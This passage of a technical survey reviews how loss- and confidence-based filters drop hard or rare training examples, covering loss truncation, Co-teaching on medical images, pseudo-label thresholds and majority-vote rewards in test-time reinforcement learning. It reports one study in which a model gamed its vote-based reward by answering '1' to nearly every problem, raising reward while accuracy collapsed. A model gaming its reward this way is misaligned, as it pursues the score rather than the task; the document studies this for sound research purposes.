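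Cao and colleagues' own method kept the whole summary and let the model reject individual names and numbers that it could not predict. It reached 39.1% on the same checker with 28.1% new words, so at least on this dataset, the gain in factuality didn't require more copying. They also suggested that some high-loss summaries may be correct but difficult, for example because writing them takes arithmetic, but they didn't test this.

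### When loss is a poor sign of error

Flores and Cohan (2024), in *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation*, tested whether unsupported references have higher losses than supported ones, using five datasets for summarizing or simplifying text. The losses did not differ significantly before fine-tuning. After one pass through the data they did, but they still overlapped heavily. On a set of simplified medical sentences, unsupported references had 2.5 times the loss of supported ones, and truncation cut the share of outputs with unsupported names, dates or numbers from 35.7% to 4.6%. On XSum, unsupported references had 1.1 times the loss, and truncation cut the share only from 76.9% to 72.6%.

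Flores and Cohan then based the cutoff only on the loss on names, dates, numbers and medical terms, since ordinary words make up most of a text's loss. This halved the error rate on two datasets but did not beat ordinary truncation on the other three. On XSum, unsupported names and numbers had a lower average loss than supported ones (0.95 against 1.35), so a filter based on them would tend to remove the wrong examples. The starting model had already trained on XSum, which may partly explain this difference.

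In *Error Norm Truncation*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2023) addressed the problem of many valid wordings with a filter that uses the probabilities of all possible next tokens. The error norm is the square root of the sum of squared differences between those probabilities and a perfect prediction, which gives 1 to the reference token and 0 to the rest. Suppose the reference token has a probability of 1%, for a loss of 4.6. If the other 99% is spread evenly over 99 tokens, the error norm is about 1.0. If one other token has the full 99%, the error norm is 1.40, close to the maximum of 1.41. Loss truncation would treat the two cases alike, but an error norm cutoff of 1.35, one of three the researchers tried, drops only the second.

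The rule protects an unusual word when many words are plausible, but it offers less protection to an unusual answer when the model strongly favors another. If a model assigns 97% probability to the usual opening token of a geometry proof and 0.1% to the opening token of a proof with complex numbers, the error norm for the second is 1.39, so the filter drops it. The filter may keep the rest of that proof, because later tokens can be quite predictable after the opening. The model could then learn how to continue such a proof but get little practice in starting one.

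The experiments mostly favored filtering. *Error Norm Truncation* corrupted translation data by adding untranslated sentences equal to half of the original data. Ordinary training then scored 28.6 on the standard BLEU scale, loss truncation 29.4 and the paper's new filter 32.4. The fixed-cutoff version of the new filter raised the score from 27.4 to 28.1 for Galician, which had 400,000 sentence pairs, and from 38.1 to 38.2 for French, which had a million, so the rarer language gained more. Models trained with either filter also predicted ordinary, unfiltered text better than models trained the standard way. That test uses log loss, which heavily penalizes giving rare words too little probability, so the result is evidence against a general loss of rare words. The average could still improve while predictions got worse on particular kinds of text.

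### Down-weighting dialogues, and whether the filter tightens

*ReSURE* (Du, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) gives high-loss samples less weight instead of dropping them when training a model on conversations. Because later turns are usually harder to predict, it groups samples by number of turns and keeps a running mean and standard deviation of the loss for each group. Each group's cutoff τ is its mean plus one standard deviation. A sample whose loss ℓ is above the cutoff gets the weight exp(−(ℓ − τ)/τ), subject to a minimum. If the cutoff is 2, a loss of 2.2 gives a weight of 0.90 and a loss of 4 gives 0.37. A warm-up on 640 high-quality dialogues sets the initial statistics.

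Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, scored 7.13 out of 10 on a conversation test judged by GPT-4. Ordinary fine-tuning on ShareGPT, a set of user conversations, lowered this to 6.08, while ReSURE raised it to 7.83. ReSURE's loss-based weights may account for only part of the gain. On another dataset, ordinary fine-tuning scored 6.97, and ReSURE scored 7.29 with the weights and 7.19 without them.

ReSURE leaves samples above the cutoff out of its running statistics, which could make the filter stricter over time. Suppose losses follow a bell curve that never changes. A cutoff one standard deviation above the mean flags 16% of samples. The other 84% have a lower mean and standard deviation, so a cutoff recalculated from them flags 31%. Two more rounds raise this to 42% and then 52%, and the cutoff never stabilizes. ReSURE's cutoff would fall more slowly because its statistics include every loss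 it has accepted since the start. By a rough calculation, it would flag about 40% of samples once the number of accepted samples had grown tenfold.

Training has the opposite effect. As the model improves, its losses fall, but the older, higher ones still count in the running mean. The cutoff therefore falls more slowly than current losses and flags fewer samples. The two effects might cancel out for typical dialogues. A rare style of dialogue is at greater risk, because its losses can't raise the cutoff while they stay above it. The model can still learn slowly from that style, because flagged samples keep a reduced weight. Grouping by number of turns protects long conversations but not rare styles, and Du and colleagues warn that their method may underrepresent "minority styles". Their main results are final scores, which don't show how the cutoff moved. Recording the flagged share of each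 kind of dialogue during training would show this.

### Familiar and unfamiliar subjects

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, tested a filter that skips every token to which the model gives a probability below 0.2, using open language models from 2024. On mathematics, the filter clearly beat ordinary fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% on five tests with the filter, compared with 22.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. The gain extended to the 2024 AIME, a difficult American contest, where the model solved 6.0% of problems before fine-tuning, 2.7% after ordinary fine-tuning and 8.8% with the filter. These tests check final answers, so they wouldn't reveal a loss of unusual solution methods, but they do show that skipping improbable tokens can help with hard problems.

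A softer version multiplies each token's influence by the probability the model gives it, so a token at 1% has a hundredth of its ordinary influence. This did about as well as the filter in mathematics. It made no clear difference in medicine, and ordinary log loss did better on puzzles where the model has to read letters drawn with keyboard characters.

*Beyond Log Likelihood* attributes the pattern to how much the model already knows. Before fine-tuning, the models gave the correct tokens an average probability of around 0.8 in mathematics, 0.5 in medicine and 0.01 in the puzzles. Even a very hard contest problem can belong to a familiar subject, where an improbable token is often noise or an arbitrary choice of words. In an unfamiliar subject, nearly every correct token is improbable. With an average of 0.01, at least 95% of the puzzle tokens must have a probability below 0.2, so the filter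 used in mathematics would skip them at the start of training.

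## Hard examples mistaken for mislabeled ones

Researchers can test filters more directly in image classification than in text, because they can take a well-labeled dataset, change some labels on purpose, and count how many correctly labeled examples a filter drops. Most studies that do this use small-loss selection, which skips the examples with the highest loss, as loss truncation does.

### Small-loss selection

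Small-loss selection relies on the tendency of neural networks to fit correct labels before wrong ones. Pan, Wei and colleagues (2025) explain this tendency in *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking*. Early in training, photographs correctly labeled "dog" push the network's parameters in similar directions and reinforce each other, while random wrong labels push in many directions and largely cancel out. The wrong labels therefore tend to keep a high loss until, with enough further training, the network memorizes them too.

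Co-teaching, which Bo Han and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses that early period. It trains two networks that start from different random parameters. Xia, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Sample Selection with Uncertainty of Losses for Learning with Noisy Labels*, set out the steps:

1. Both networks compute their losses on the same small batch of examples.
2. Each network selects the examples with the lowest loss. The share it selects starts near 100% and falls over the first ten passes through the data until it equals the share of correct labels, which someone has to know or estimate. With 20% wrong labels, it settles at 80%.
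3. Each network trains on the examples that the other one selected.

Exchanging selections makes it harder for a network to reinforce its own mistakes. A network that trained on its own selections would fit any mislabeled example it had selected, which would lower the loss on that example and lead the network to select it again. But if both networks learn common patterns first, examples from a rare class will have a high loss in both, and swapping selections won't restore the examples that both exclude.

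The explanation by Pan and colleagues implies two weaknesses. The network learns a rare class late because the class has few examples to reinforce each other. It may also learn systematic errors early, such as trucks labeled as cars, because these errors do reinforce each other.

### Losses in different classes

The guarantee that Gui and colleagues proved for small-loss selection covers only examples with the same label. In their proof, a network that fits the noisy data ideally gives each label a probability equal to the rate at which images of that true class receive it. If 40% of cats carry the label "dog", the network gives every cat a 40% chance of being a dog, and a cat labeled "dog" has a loss of 0.92. Suppose only 35% of foxes carry the right label, with the wrong labels spread thinly over many classes. A correctly labeled fox then has a loss of 1.05. A cutoff of 1 would drop the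 correctly labeled foxes and keep the mislabeled cats, even though both classes meet the guarantee's conditions.

Gui and colleagues also proved how far a real network can depart from the ideal one before the guarantee stops applying. Suppose 80% of foxes are labeled "fox" and so are 5% of dogs. The network's probabilities may then be wrong by up to half the difference, or 37.5 percentage points. A network that has seen few foxes might give them only a 10% chance of being labeled "fox", which is 70 points too low. The guarantee then no longer applies, even though most foxes are labeled correctly.

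Gui and colleagues recommend selecting examples class by class, and they tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes of equal size. In some classes, they relabeled 40% of the images as a similar class, such as cats as dogs. Class-by-class selection raised the share of correct labels in the selected data from 92% to 95%. Because the filter selected about as many examples as had correct labels, it also discarded fewer of the correctly labeled examples, about 5% instead of about 8%. Selecting class by class made almost no difference when the labeling errors were random.

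### A test on medical images

*Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* introduced LNMBench, which compares ten methods on seven sets of medical images. Four are Co-teaching and closely related methods. Two others, DISC and DivideMix, also select examples but train on the rejected images with labels the model supplies. The remaining four try to limit the damage from wrong labels without dropping any images.

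To create example-dependent errors, the researchers trained a network on correctly labeled images and drew each wrong label from its predictions. A mislabeled mole that looks like a melanoma would often get the label "melanoma". But the chance of an error varied at random from image to image, so the errors did not cluster on hard images the way real errors probably do.

Co-teaching ended at 86.5% accuracy on images of colorectal tissue in nine classes of similar size when half the labels were wrong, compared with 56.5% for ordinary training. Its filter kept nearly all the correctly labeled examples.

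Co-teaching did worse on DermaMNIST, a set of 10,015 skin images in seven classes. Two thirds of the images show ordinary moles. With 20% of the labels wrong, ordinary training ended at 80.0% accuracy and Co-teaching at 73.1%. Early in training, Co-teaching discarded every correctly labeled example of classes 3 and 6, and the final model's accuracy on both was zero. Those examples had higher losses than most of the mislabeled images. Once the filter rejects a whole class, the network no longer trains on it, so its loss is unlikely to fall.

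Those two classes make up only about 2.6% of the images, so they can account for at most 2.6 of the 6.9 points that Co-teaching lost. The rest of the loss must come from other classes, where the filter kept most of the correct examples but also let in many wrong ones. At a 20% error rate, about 940 moles in the training set are labeled as other diseases, while class 3 has only about 80 images in total.

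Two of the other methods, Co-teaching+ and DivideMix, ended at 66.9% and 66.7% accuracy. A model that answered "mole" every time would score 66.9%. These models may not have done this, but their overall accuracy is little evidence of how well they recognized the other six classes.

Filtering can still work better on the same images. With half the labels wrong, Co-teaching scored 65.7% on DermaMNIST, compared with 55.4% for ordinary training, though it was still worse in most classes other than moles. It also beat ordinary training by two to three points on datasets of blood cells and organ CT scans with 20% wrong labels, which also have uneven classes.

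To isolate the effect of uneven classes, the researchers removed tissue images until the largest class was 100 times the size of the smallest. With 20% wrong labels, Co-teaching still had higher overall accuracy than ordinary training (87.6% against 82.5%), but it now did worse on the rare classes. On the full dataset, it had done better in every class. Either the imbalance or the smaller dataset caused this reversal, which could not be seen in overall accuracy.

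### Which diseases the filter lost

Class 3 in DermaMNIST is dermatofibroma, a benign skin growth. Class 6 is vascular lesions, mostly harmless blood vessel growths such as cherry angiomas. Each class makes up a little over 1% of the images. Melanoma, the most dangerous disease in the set, is class 4 and makes up about 11%.

Co-teaching kept most of the correct examples in every class except 3 and 6, so it did not erase melanoma. It also kept many mislabeled images in those classes, and LNMBench reports that this lowered accuracy but does not discuss melanoma separately. Any harm to melanoma detection would therefore have come mainly from these wrong labels. The cases Co-teaching did erase were the rarest and mostly benign.

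The results on eye disease are more worrying. DRTiD contains photographs of retinas graded as healthy or as having mild, moderate, severe or proliferative retinopathy, the last being an advanced stage that can cause blindness. Community health workers supplied the training labels, so the errors are real, and experts supplied the test labels. Co-teaching did about as well as ordinary training on the first three grades but failed completely on severe and proliferative retinopathy, which a screening program most needs to catch. Its overall accuracy was 38.3%, compared with 46.4% for ordinary training and 56.0% for a modified loss function that drops no examples. LNMBench does not report how many correct examples the filter dropped here, so the failure may have another cause.

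### Separate cutoffs for each class

A network is usually more confident about common classes, so a single confidence cutoff favors them. LNMBench proposes MedSSL, which sets each class's cutoff according to how many examples the class has. MedSSL raised DISC's final accuracy from 45.2% to 57.2% on DRTiD, from 54.0% to 68.5% on a larger set of retina photographs, and from 31.4% to 40.7% on chest X-rays. These gains moved DISC from below ordinary training to above it on all three datasets.

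MedSSL includes two other changes, softer labels at the start of training and an extra term in the loss, and no experiment separates their effects from that of the cutoffs. The researchers did not test it on DermaMNIST, where the filter's losses were clearest. The published formula for the cutoffs also seems to contain a mistake, because it gives the smallest class the cutoff meant for large classes and vice versa. Gui and colleagues' results are better evidence that selecting by class can help, but their classes were equal in size.

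### Why rare examples can matter for accuracy

If filtering out suspect labels stops a model from learning a disease that makes up 1% of cases, accuracy can fall by at most one percentage point. But a dataset can contain many rare kinds of example that are common when taken together, and losing them all can lower accuracy by more. In 2020 the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman used this "long tail" to explain why a model may need to memorize unusual training examples to reach the best accuracy.

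Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 rare skin conditions each account for one case in 10,000, together making up 10% of cases. In a training set of 10,000 images, about 370 of them will appear exactly once. Nothing else in the data resembles those images, so their labels are hard to tell from errors. If a single image is enough for the model to recognize the next case, a filter that drops all 370 lowers its accuracy by 3.7 percentage points.

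The size of the effect depends on how rare the conditions are. If each accounted for one case in a million, only about ten of the 1,000 would appear in the training set, and dropping them would lower accuracy by a thousandth of a percentage point. Dropping them could still matter if one of them were deadly, even though average accuracy would barely change.

### When training favors high-loss examples

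If rare examples are valuable and have high losses, a natural response is to favor high-loss examples. *When does loss-based prioritization fail?* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2021) tested Selective Backprop, which does this to save computation. It ranks each example's loss against recent losses and is more likely to train on examples near the top. On the original CIFAR-10 images, the version that uses about a third of the examples nearly matched ordinary training, with an error rate of 4.4% compared with 4.3%, and reached the target error rate with a third of the training updates.

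Wrong labels reversed the result, making Selective Backprop less accurate than ordinary training. When Hu and colleagues gave random labels to a quarter of the images, the error rate was 12.3% with Selective Backprop and 8.5% with ordinary training. With random labels on half of the images, the rates were 33.7% and 13.3%. Selective Backprop was choosing the randomly labeled images more often than the clean ones.

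Another version favored images on which the model's predictions were spread over several classes, whatever the label. When half the labels were randomized, it reached its target with half the usual updates. It did slightly worse than the loss-based version when half of the images were random static, probably because a model's predictions on static stay spread out however long it trains.

### Looking for a better sign than loss

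Several methods try to separate hard examples from mislabeled ones by using more than the current loss. Xia and colleagues average each example's loss over several passes, then subtract an amount that is larger for examples the network has rarely trained on, so that rejected examples can be used in training again. If the loss then falls, the example was probably correct but unfamiliar, and if it stays high, the label is more likely to be wrong.

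They tested this on handwritten digits after removing 99% of the images of 0 to 4, which left those digits at about 1% of the data. The rare digits made up only 0.05% to 0.12% of what Co-teaching selected, depending on the error rate. The new rule raised this to between 0.32% and 0.60%, still below their share of the data. At the lowest error rate, the new rule's accuracy was nearly 30 points higher than the other filters'.

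Forouzesh and Thiran (2023), in *Differences Between Hard and Noisy-labeled Samples*, measured how far each image's internal representation, a list of numbers the network computes for the image, was from the average for its labeled class. They measured this when the network first got half of its training labels right. In their experiments, the distance grew as labels became less reliable but not as examples became harder. Their filter combines this distance with how often the network predicted the given label during training. It sorts the examples into easy, hard and mislabeled clusters and drops only the mislabeled ones.

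To check this, the researchers built datasets in which they knew which examples were hard. In one, the hardest classes had a sixteenth as many images as the easiest, and 20% of all labels were wrong.

| Filter | Correct hard examples kept | Wrong labels removed | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the half with the lowest loss | 3% | 69% | 25.8% |
| Cluster by loss at the end of training | 57% | 10% | 31.1% |
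| Cluster by total loss during training | 12% | 52% | 30.3% |
| Cluster by distance and past predictions | 61% | 46% | 34.9% |

The filter that removed only 10% of the wrong labels led to better accuracy than the one that removed 69%, which suggests that losing hard examples did more damage here than keeping wrong labels. The setup favored that result because the lowest-loss filter discarded half of the data when only a fifth was wrong, and because the test set gave rare classes the same weight as common ones. The comparison doesn't include a model trained on all the data, so it can't show whether any of the filters was better than no filtering.

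The distance-based filter had less of an advantage in other tests. When the hard images were more varied, or closer to the boundary between two classes, clustering by total loss did slightly better. On photographs with real human labeling errors, the distance-based filter reached 89.9% on a version of CIFAR-10, compared with 85.5% for the lowest-loss filter. On a set of animal photographs, it was within a third of a percentage point of four of the other six methods.

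Pan and colleagues follow how the model's confidence changes. For a photograph labeled "dog", their method tracks the gaps between the probability of "dog" and the probability of each other class. If a statistical test finds that all the gaps are growing, the method treats the label as correct, even when the loss is still high. It adds these examples to the ones an ordinary filter selects for training, so it can only reduce the number of correctly labeled examples discarded, though it may also let in some wrong labels.

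On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of equal size, adding this rule to a loss-based filter raised the average share of correctly labeled examples kept from 69% to 82%. Average accuracy over the same four kinds of label error rose from 64.8% to 67.0%. This is fairly direct evidence that the filter had been dropping useful examples. The largest accuracy gain, 3.6 points, came with systematic errors, which loss-based filters handle worst. Adding the rule to the strongest existing filter helped less, by 0.6 points on average across CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

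Because those classes are equal in size, the experiment is better evidence about hard examples than about rare ones. A network trained mostly on moles may at first become more confident that every skin image is a mole. The gap between "dermatofibroma" and "mole" would then shrink for a correctly labeled dermatofibroma, so the rule would not stop it from being treated as mislabeled.

### When most labels in a rare group are wrong

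Signs of mislabeling taken from the noisy data can mislead when errors are concentrated in a small group. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, using Waterbirds, a set of images in which waterbirds usually appear over water and landbirds over land. Models tend to learn the background instead of the bird and get exceptions wrong, such as a waterbird in a forest. The researchers put wrong labels only on these exceptions and measured accuracy on the group where the model did worst.

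An earlier method corrects labels by comparing each image with similar ones. Its worst-group accuracy fell from 88.1% when 10% of the exceptions were mislabeled to 7.5% when 60% were. Random guessing would score 50%, so the model had learned the wrong answer for that group.

POTER, a method by Jo and colleagues, relies on a small set of trusted images with correct labels and known backgrounds. Within each label, it finds the way to match the training set to the trusted exceptions with the smallest total distance, where two images are farther apart the less they resemble each other. Each training image gets a score f, which measures how much the total distance would rise if that image counted for more. The image's weight in training is proportional to e^(−f/τ), where a smaller τ makes the weights more unequal. A landbird mislabeled "waterbird" looks unlike the trusted waterbirds, so it gets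 little weight. A correctly labeled waterbird on land gets a lot, and the calculation doesn't use its loss.

On the original Waterbirds labels, POTER had higher worst-group accuracy than ordinary training (90.9% versus 62.6%) but lower average accuracy (92.7% versus 97.3%). With 60% of the exceptions mislabeled, POTER's worst-group accuracy was 78.3%.

The result at 60% requires the trusted images. With only two possible labels, the wrong label is then the more common one among the exceptions, and the labels alone don't show that it is wrong. POTER needs trusted examples of the groups it is supposed to protect, and Jo and colleagues leave open what happens when a group has no examples in the trusted set.

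## Confidence filters on labels a model makes for itself

Labels from people are expensive, so many training methods have a model label the data and then treat those labels, called pseudo-labels, as correct. Filters usually select pseudo-labels by the model's confidence, because each one is the model's own prediction and so can't be checked for conflict with that prediction.

### Thresholds for pseudo-labels

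FixMatch, an influential image-classification method from 2020, keeps a pseudo-label only if its probability is above a fixed threshold. *A Step Towards Robust Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar rule to adapt a classifier to new kinds of images. If the probability of an image's most likely class reaches the threshold, that class becomes the image's pseudo-label. Otherwise, training skips the image for that round. The method also lowers the threshold over time, so later rounds may use images that were skipped earlier.

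As with the medical images, a single cutoff favors classes that the model has already learned well. Suppose a skin-image classifier is typically 97% confident on moles but only 70% confident on dermatofibromas (the rare growths that Co-teaching lost), even when it labels them correctly. A 95% threshold then keeps most moles and drops nearly every correctly labeled dermatofibroma. It also keeps any dermatofibroma that the classifier labels as a mole with 97% confidence, so the few dermatofibromas left in training may have the wrong label.

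FlexMatch (2021) lowers the threshold for classes that the model is slower to learn. This brings back some of the discarded examples, but probably also lets in more wrong labels. It doesn't remove confident mistakes, and it applies the same threshold to unusual-looking moles as to ordinary ones.

### Confidence and the value of a correct solution

A model's confidence in a written solution to a math problem can be the average probability it gives the tokens in the final answer, given the reasoning before them. *Confidence as a Reward* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that this is a useful sign of correctness. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, had to find the one correct solution among ten, picking the solution with the highest confidence worked 27% of the time, compared with 13% for having the model grade the solutions and 10% for guessing.

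Du and colleagues also tested which solutions are best to train on. The Qwen model wrote 30 solutions to each problem in MATH, a standard set of competition problems. They trained another model, Llama-3-8B, on either the highest-confidence or the lowest-confidence correct solutions. Training on the low-confidence solutions led to significantly better test scores, whichever of three models was used to measure confidence. Both sets contained only correct solutions, so wrong answers can't explain the difference. Difficulty might explain part of it, if more of the low-confidence solutions were to harder problems.

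Unfamiliar solutions aren't always better, though. The model had trouble learning from the human-written solutions that came with the dataset.

High confidence was thus evidence that a solution was correct, but among correct solutions, the more confident ones tended to be less useful for training. Only gold labels can separate the two effects. Without them, a filter that keeps confident solutions removes many wrong answers, but also the correct solutions that would have taught the model most.

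### Majority votes as rewards

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which researchers introduced in 2025, measures confidence by agreement. It trains a model on problems without an answer key, often the test problems themselves:

1. The model attempts a problem many times, for example 64.
2. The most common final answer becomes the pseudo-label. People call it the majority answer, though it may have far less than half of the votes.
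3. Attempts with that answer get a reward of 1, and the others get 0.
4. Training makes the rewarded attempts more likely and the others less likely.

The reward depends only on the final answer, so an unusual method that leads to the majority answer still gets the full reward. A less common answer gets no reward, even if it is valid. For example, if a problem asks for any number with a certain property, and 40% of attempts correctly answer 12 while 30% correctly answer 18, training treats 18 as a mistake. *MS-TTRL* (2026), which deals with problems with several solutions, describes answer frequency as central to most methods of this kind.

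The size of each update depends on the whole group of attempts. A widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If a fraction f of the attempts gets a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, each rewarded attempt has the weight

√((1 − f) / f),

as Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *What If Consensus Lies?*, point out. The weight is 0.33 when 90% of attempts agree, 1 when half do, and 3 when only 10% do. An answer with 10% of the votes has fewer attempts behind it, but each counts nine times as much, so in total it gets the same weight as an answer with 90%.

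This is useful with gold labels, because the model needs to learn the correct answers it rarely finds. But when the labels come from votes, the same formula gives the most weight per attempt to the answers with the least support. Such answers are common on hard problems, and *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the share of problems with a wrong majority answer rises sharply with difficulty.

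When the majority answer is wrong, some of the rewards can still be correct. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) therefore measures the accuracy of the labels and of the individual rewards separately. Suppose 20 of 64 attempts agree on a wrong answer, 4 are right, and the other 40 give various other wrong answers. The label is wrong, but those 40 attempts get a reward of 0, just as they would with a gold label, so the reward accuracy is 62.5%. The other 24 attempts get the wrong reward, so training reinforces the 20 wrong ones and discourages the 4 right ones.

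### Abstaining when the vote is weak

Yan and colleagues designed SCRL, a filter for weak votes. It rewards the majority answer only if that answer has at least 37.5% of the votes and leads the runner-up by more than 12.5 percentage points. Otherwise, it rewards no answer. It also penalizes answers that are both rare and uncertain. An answer is rare if it has less than 12.5% of the votes, and uncertain if the model's next-token probabilities were at least as spread out as in its average attempt at the problem.

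Suppose 32 attempts produce five different answers:

| Answer | Votes | Share | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13 | 40.6% | +0.41 |
| B | 8 | 25.0% | 0 |
| C | 6 | 18.8% | 0 |
| D | 3 | 9.4% | −0.03 if uncertain, otherwise 0 |
| E | 2 | 6.3% | −0.06 if uncertain, otherwise 0 |

These figures leave out a small extra term that favors attempts with low uncertainty. Answer A leads by 15.6 points, so it gets a reward. If one of the 13 attempts that answered A had answered B instead, A would still have had 37.5% of the votes but a lead of only 9.4 points, and SCRL would have abstained.

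Suppose E is the right answer. SCRL doesn't penalize the two attempts that gave E if the model wrote them with below-average uncertainty, but this exemption protects them mainly when the filter abstains. When A gets a reward, their reward of 0 is below the group's average, so GRPO makes them less likely anyway.

Yan and colleagues trained small open models on test problems without showing them the answers. On AIME25, the 2025 edition of the American contest, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 2.6% with plain voting and 8.4% with SCRL. A 7-billion-parameter mathematics model scored 16.8% with plain voting and 26.9% with SCRL. The contest has 30 problems, so the gains were about two and three problems. On MATH-500, an easier test, the two methods were within 1.3 points of each other. SCRL's filter, which abstains mostly on hard problems, therefore helped most on the hardest test. It helped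 a stronger reasoning model less. That model scored 59.3% on AIME25 with plain voting and 60.2% with SCRL.

Abstaining did not help on its own. Without the penalties, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 1.2% on AIME25, less than with plain voting and less than its 1.9% before training. With the penalties but without the voting thresholds, it scored 3.9%. It scored 3.6% when the filter penalized every rare answer, including those the model gave with fairly high confidence. This suggests that some rare answers were worth exempting from the penalty, though the scores differ by only one or two problems.

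On Minerva, a set of physics-based problems, SCRL lowered the smaller model's score from 31.6% to 29.5%. Yan and colleagues think the filter abstained too often because the model lacked knowledge of physics and because correct answers can take several forms. If some attempts answer 9.8 and others 9.81, the vote splits and both answers may fall short of the threshold, in which case the filter discards correct feedback. The larger model scored 41.6% on Minerva with SCRL, but with plain voting it peaked at 14.5% and then got much worse.

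### When most attempts agree on a wrong answer

A threshold on agreement can't catch a wrong answer that the model gives consistently. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two causes of a wrong vote. One is an unlucky sample, in which a wrong answer wins although the model gives the right one more often overall. More attempts make this less likely. The other is that the model's most common answer is wrong, in which case more attempts make a wrong vote more likely. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 60% of the time, the wrong answer wins the vote 60% of the time with one attempt, 85% with 25 and 98% with 101.

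They observed the second problem in a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on AIME25. Nearly all of its majority answers were wrong from the start. As training continued, its accuracy fell to zero while agreement among its attempts approached 100%, so the votes became more trustworthy by SCRL's standard of agreement.

The researchers' own method makes smaller updates when the majority answer has less support, which doesn't help when a wrong answer has strong support. It matched or beat the best of three earlier methods in 24 of 30 comparisons, but it also collapsed with this model on AIME25.

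*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) describes another collapse, in which a small model trained on majority votes came to answer "1" to almost every problem. Its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, about the share of problems for which "1" was correct, while its average training reward rose from 1.35 to 2.00. The paper proposes applying the reward directly only to the reasoning before the final answer, and not to the answer's tokens. With this change, accuracy stayed close to that of training with gold labels.

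### Gold labels and proofs for doubtful votes

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, tested a perfect filter on votes, which skipped every problem where the majority answer was wrong. Training on the unfiltered votes improved three models at first and then made them rapidly worse. With the filter, performance stayed stable, even though such a filter mostly drops problems that the model finds hard. The filter isn't practical, because it needs the gold labels that voting is meant to replace.

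The practical method, CARE, acquires gold labels for 20% of the problems. A small classifier estimates how likely each majority answer is to be right, using the model's internal state, the spread of the votes and the length of the attempts. CARE trains on the majority answers that this classifier rates most reliable. From the remaining problems, a second classifier selects those where a gold label would change the update most. CARE gets gold labels for these and drops the rest.

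The table gives average scores on six mathematics tests, in percent, for models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters.

| | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority votes only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| Gold labels for a random 20%, votes for the rest | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| CARE, with gold labels for 20% | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| Gold labels for all problems | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

Adding gold labels at random barely helped while the wrong votes stayed in the data. CARE also helped on the hardest tests. On problems from a Harvard–MIT contest, the largest model scored 2.9% with plain voting, 10.7% with CARE and 10.6% with gold labels for everything.

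CARE probably still drops some kinds of hard problem more than others. By its formula, a gold label changes the update most when the model sometimes finds the right answer but more often gives one particular wrong answer. The change is smaller when the model never solves the problem, so CARE is more likely to drop it. Dropping it loses little, because a gold label would give every attempt a reward of 0 and the model would learn nothing. But a full reference solution might have helped, as it did in the self-improvement experiments of Ding and colleagues.

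*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses proofs to check the majority answer. The system translates the problem and that answer into Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and looks for a proof. If it finds one, it rewards the attempts that gave that answer. Mistakes in translation make the check imperfect. It failed to confirm 12% of the correct answers, and 15.5% of the answers it accepted were wrong.

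An answer without a proof may be wrong, or it may be right but hard to translate or prove. Chen and colleagues compared several ways of treating such answers. The table shows average scores, in percent, on nine tests of mathematics, code and general ability.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain majority voting | 32.6 | 30.9 | 41.4 |
| No proof: reward the majority answer anyway | 28.3 | 30.6 | 34.2 |
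| No proof: give no reward | 33.5 | 30.6 | 43.2 |
| No proof: shift reward to other answers | 35.4 | 31.9 | 43.9 |
| Gold labels | 35.6 | 31.5 | 43.9 |

Abstaining came close to the best option for the largest model but lowered the smallest model's score by about two points. These differences may not be reliable. Under the published formula, rewarding the majority answer with or without a proof is the same as plain majority voting, yet the first two rows differ by seven points for the largest model. Unless the implementations differed in some other way, results can vary widely between runs when training is prone to collapse.

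The option that shifts reward to other answers doesn't favor the rarest ones. If eight attempts split 4, 2, 1 and 1 among four answers, each attempt with the majority answer gets about 0, each with the second most common answer gets about +0.09, and each with an answer that appears only once gets about −0.08. A correct but unusual answer that appears only once would therefore get less than the unproved majority answer.

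### Scattered errors and shared errors

Majority voting often works well for a while, even though many of its labels are wrong. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains this by considering the whole batch of problems in a training step, which all change the same parameters. At normal batch sizes, a problem's own update accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. A wrong label therefore matters mainly if it pushes the model in the same direction as other wrong labels.

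Errors that push in unrelated directions largely cancel, as random wrong labels on photographs do. The sum of 100 such errors is only about 10 times the size of one, while 100 errors in the same direction add up to 100 times the size of one. Updates from correct labels partly share a direction, so in a large batch they outweigh scattered errors. Wilson and colleagues proved that scattered errors stop affecting the direction of the update as the batch grows, however common they are. Increasing the batch size doesn't remove the deviation caused by errors that share a direction.

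To test this, they compared the updates from majority votes and gold labels on the same attempts by five models. After correcting for sampling noise, they found that the two updates pointed in the same direction, within the margin of error. They then flipped some of one model's gold rewards, either at random or by a rule that marked the longest correct attempts as wrong and the shortest wrong attempts as correct. The table shows how well the resulting update agreed with the original one. A value of 1 means the same direction, 0 means an unrelated direction, and a negative value means a partly opposite one. Estimates can slightly exceed 1 by chance.

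| Share of rewards flipped | At random | By length |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

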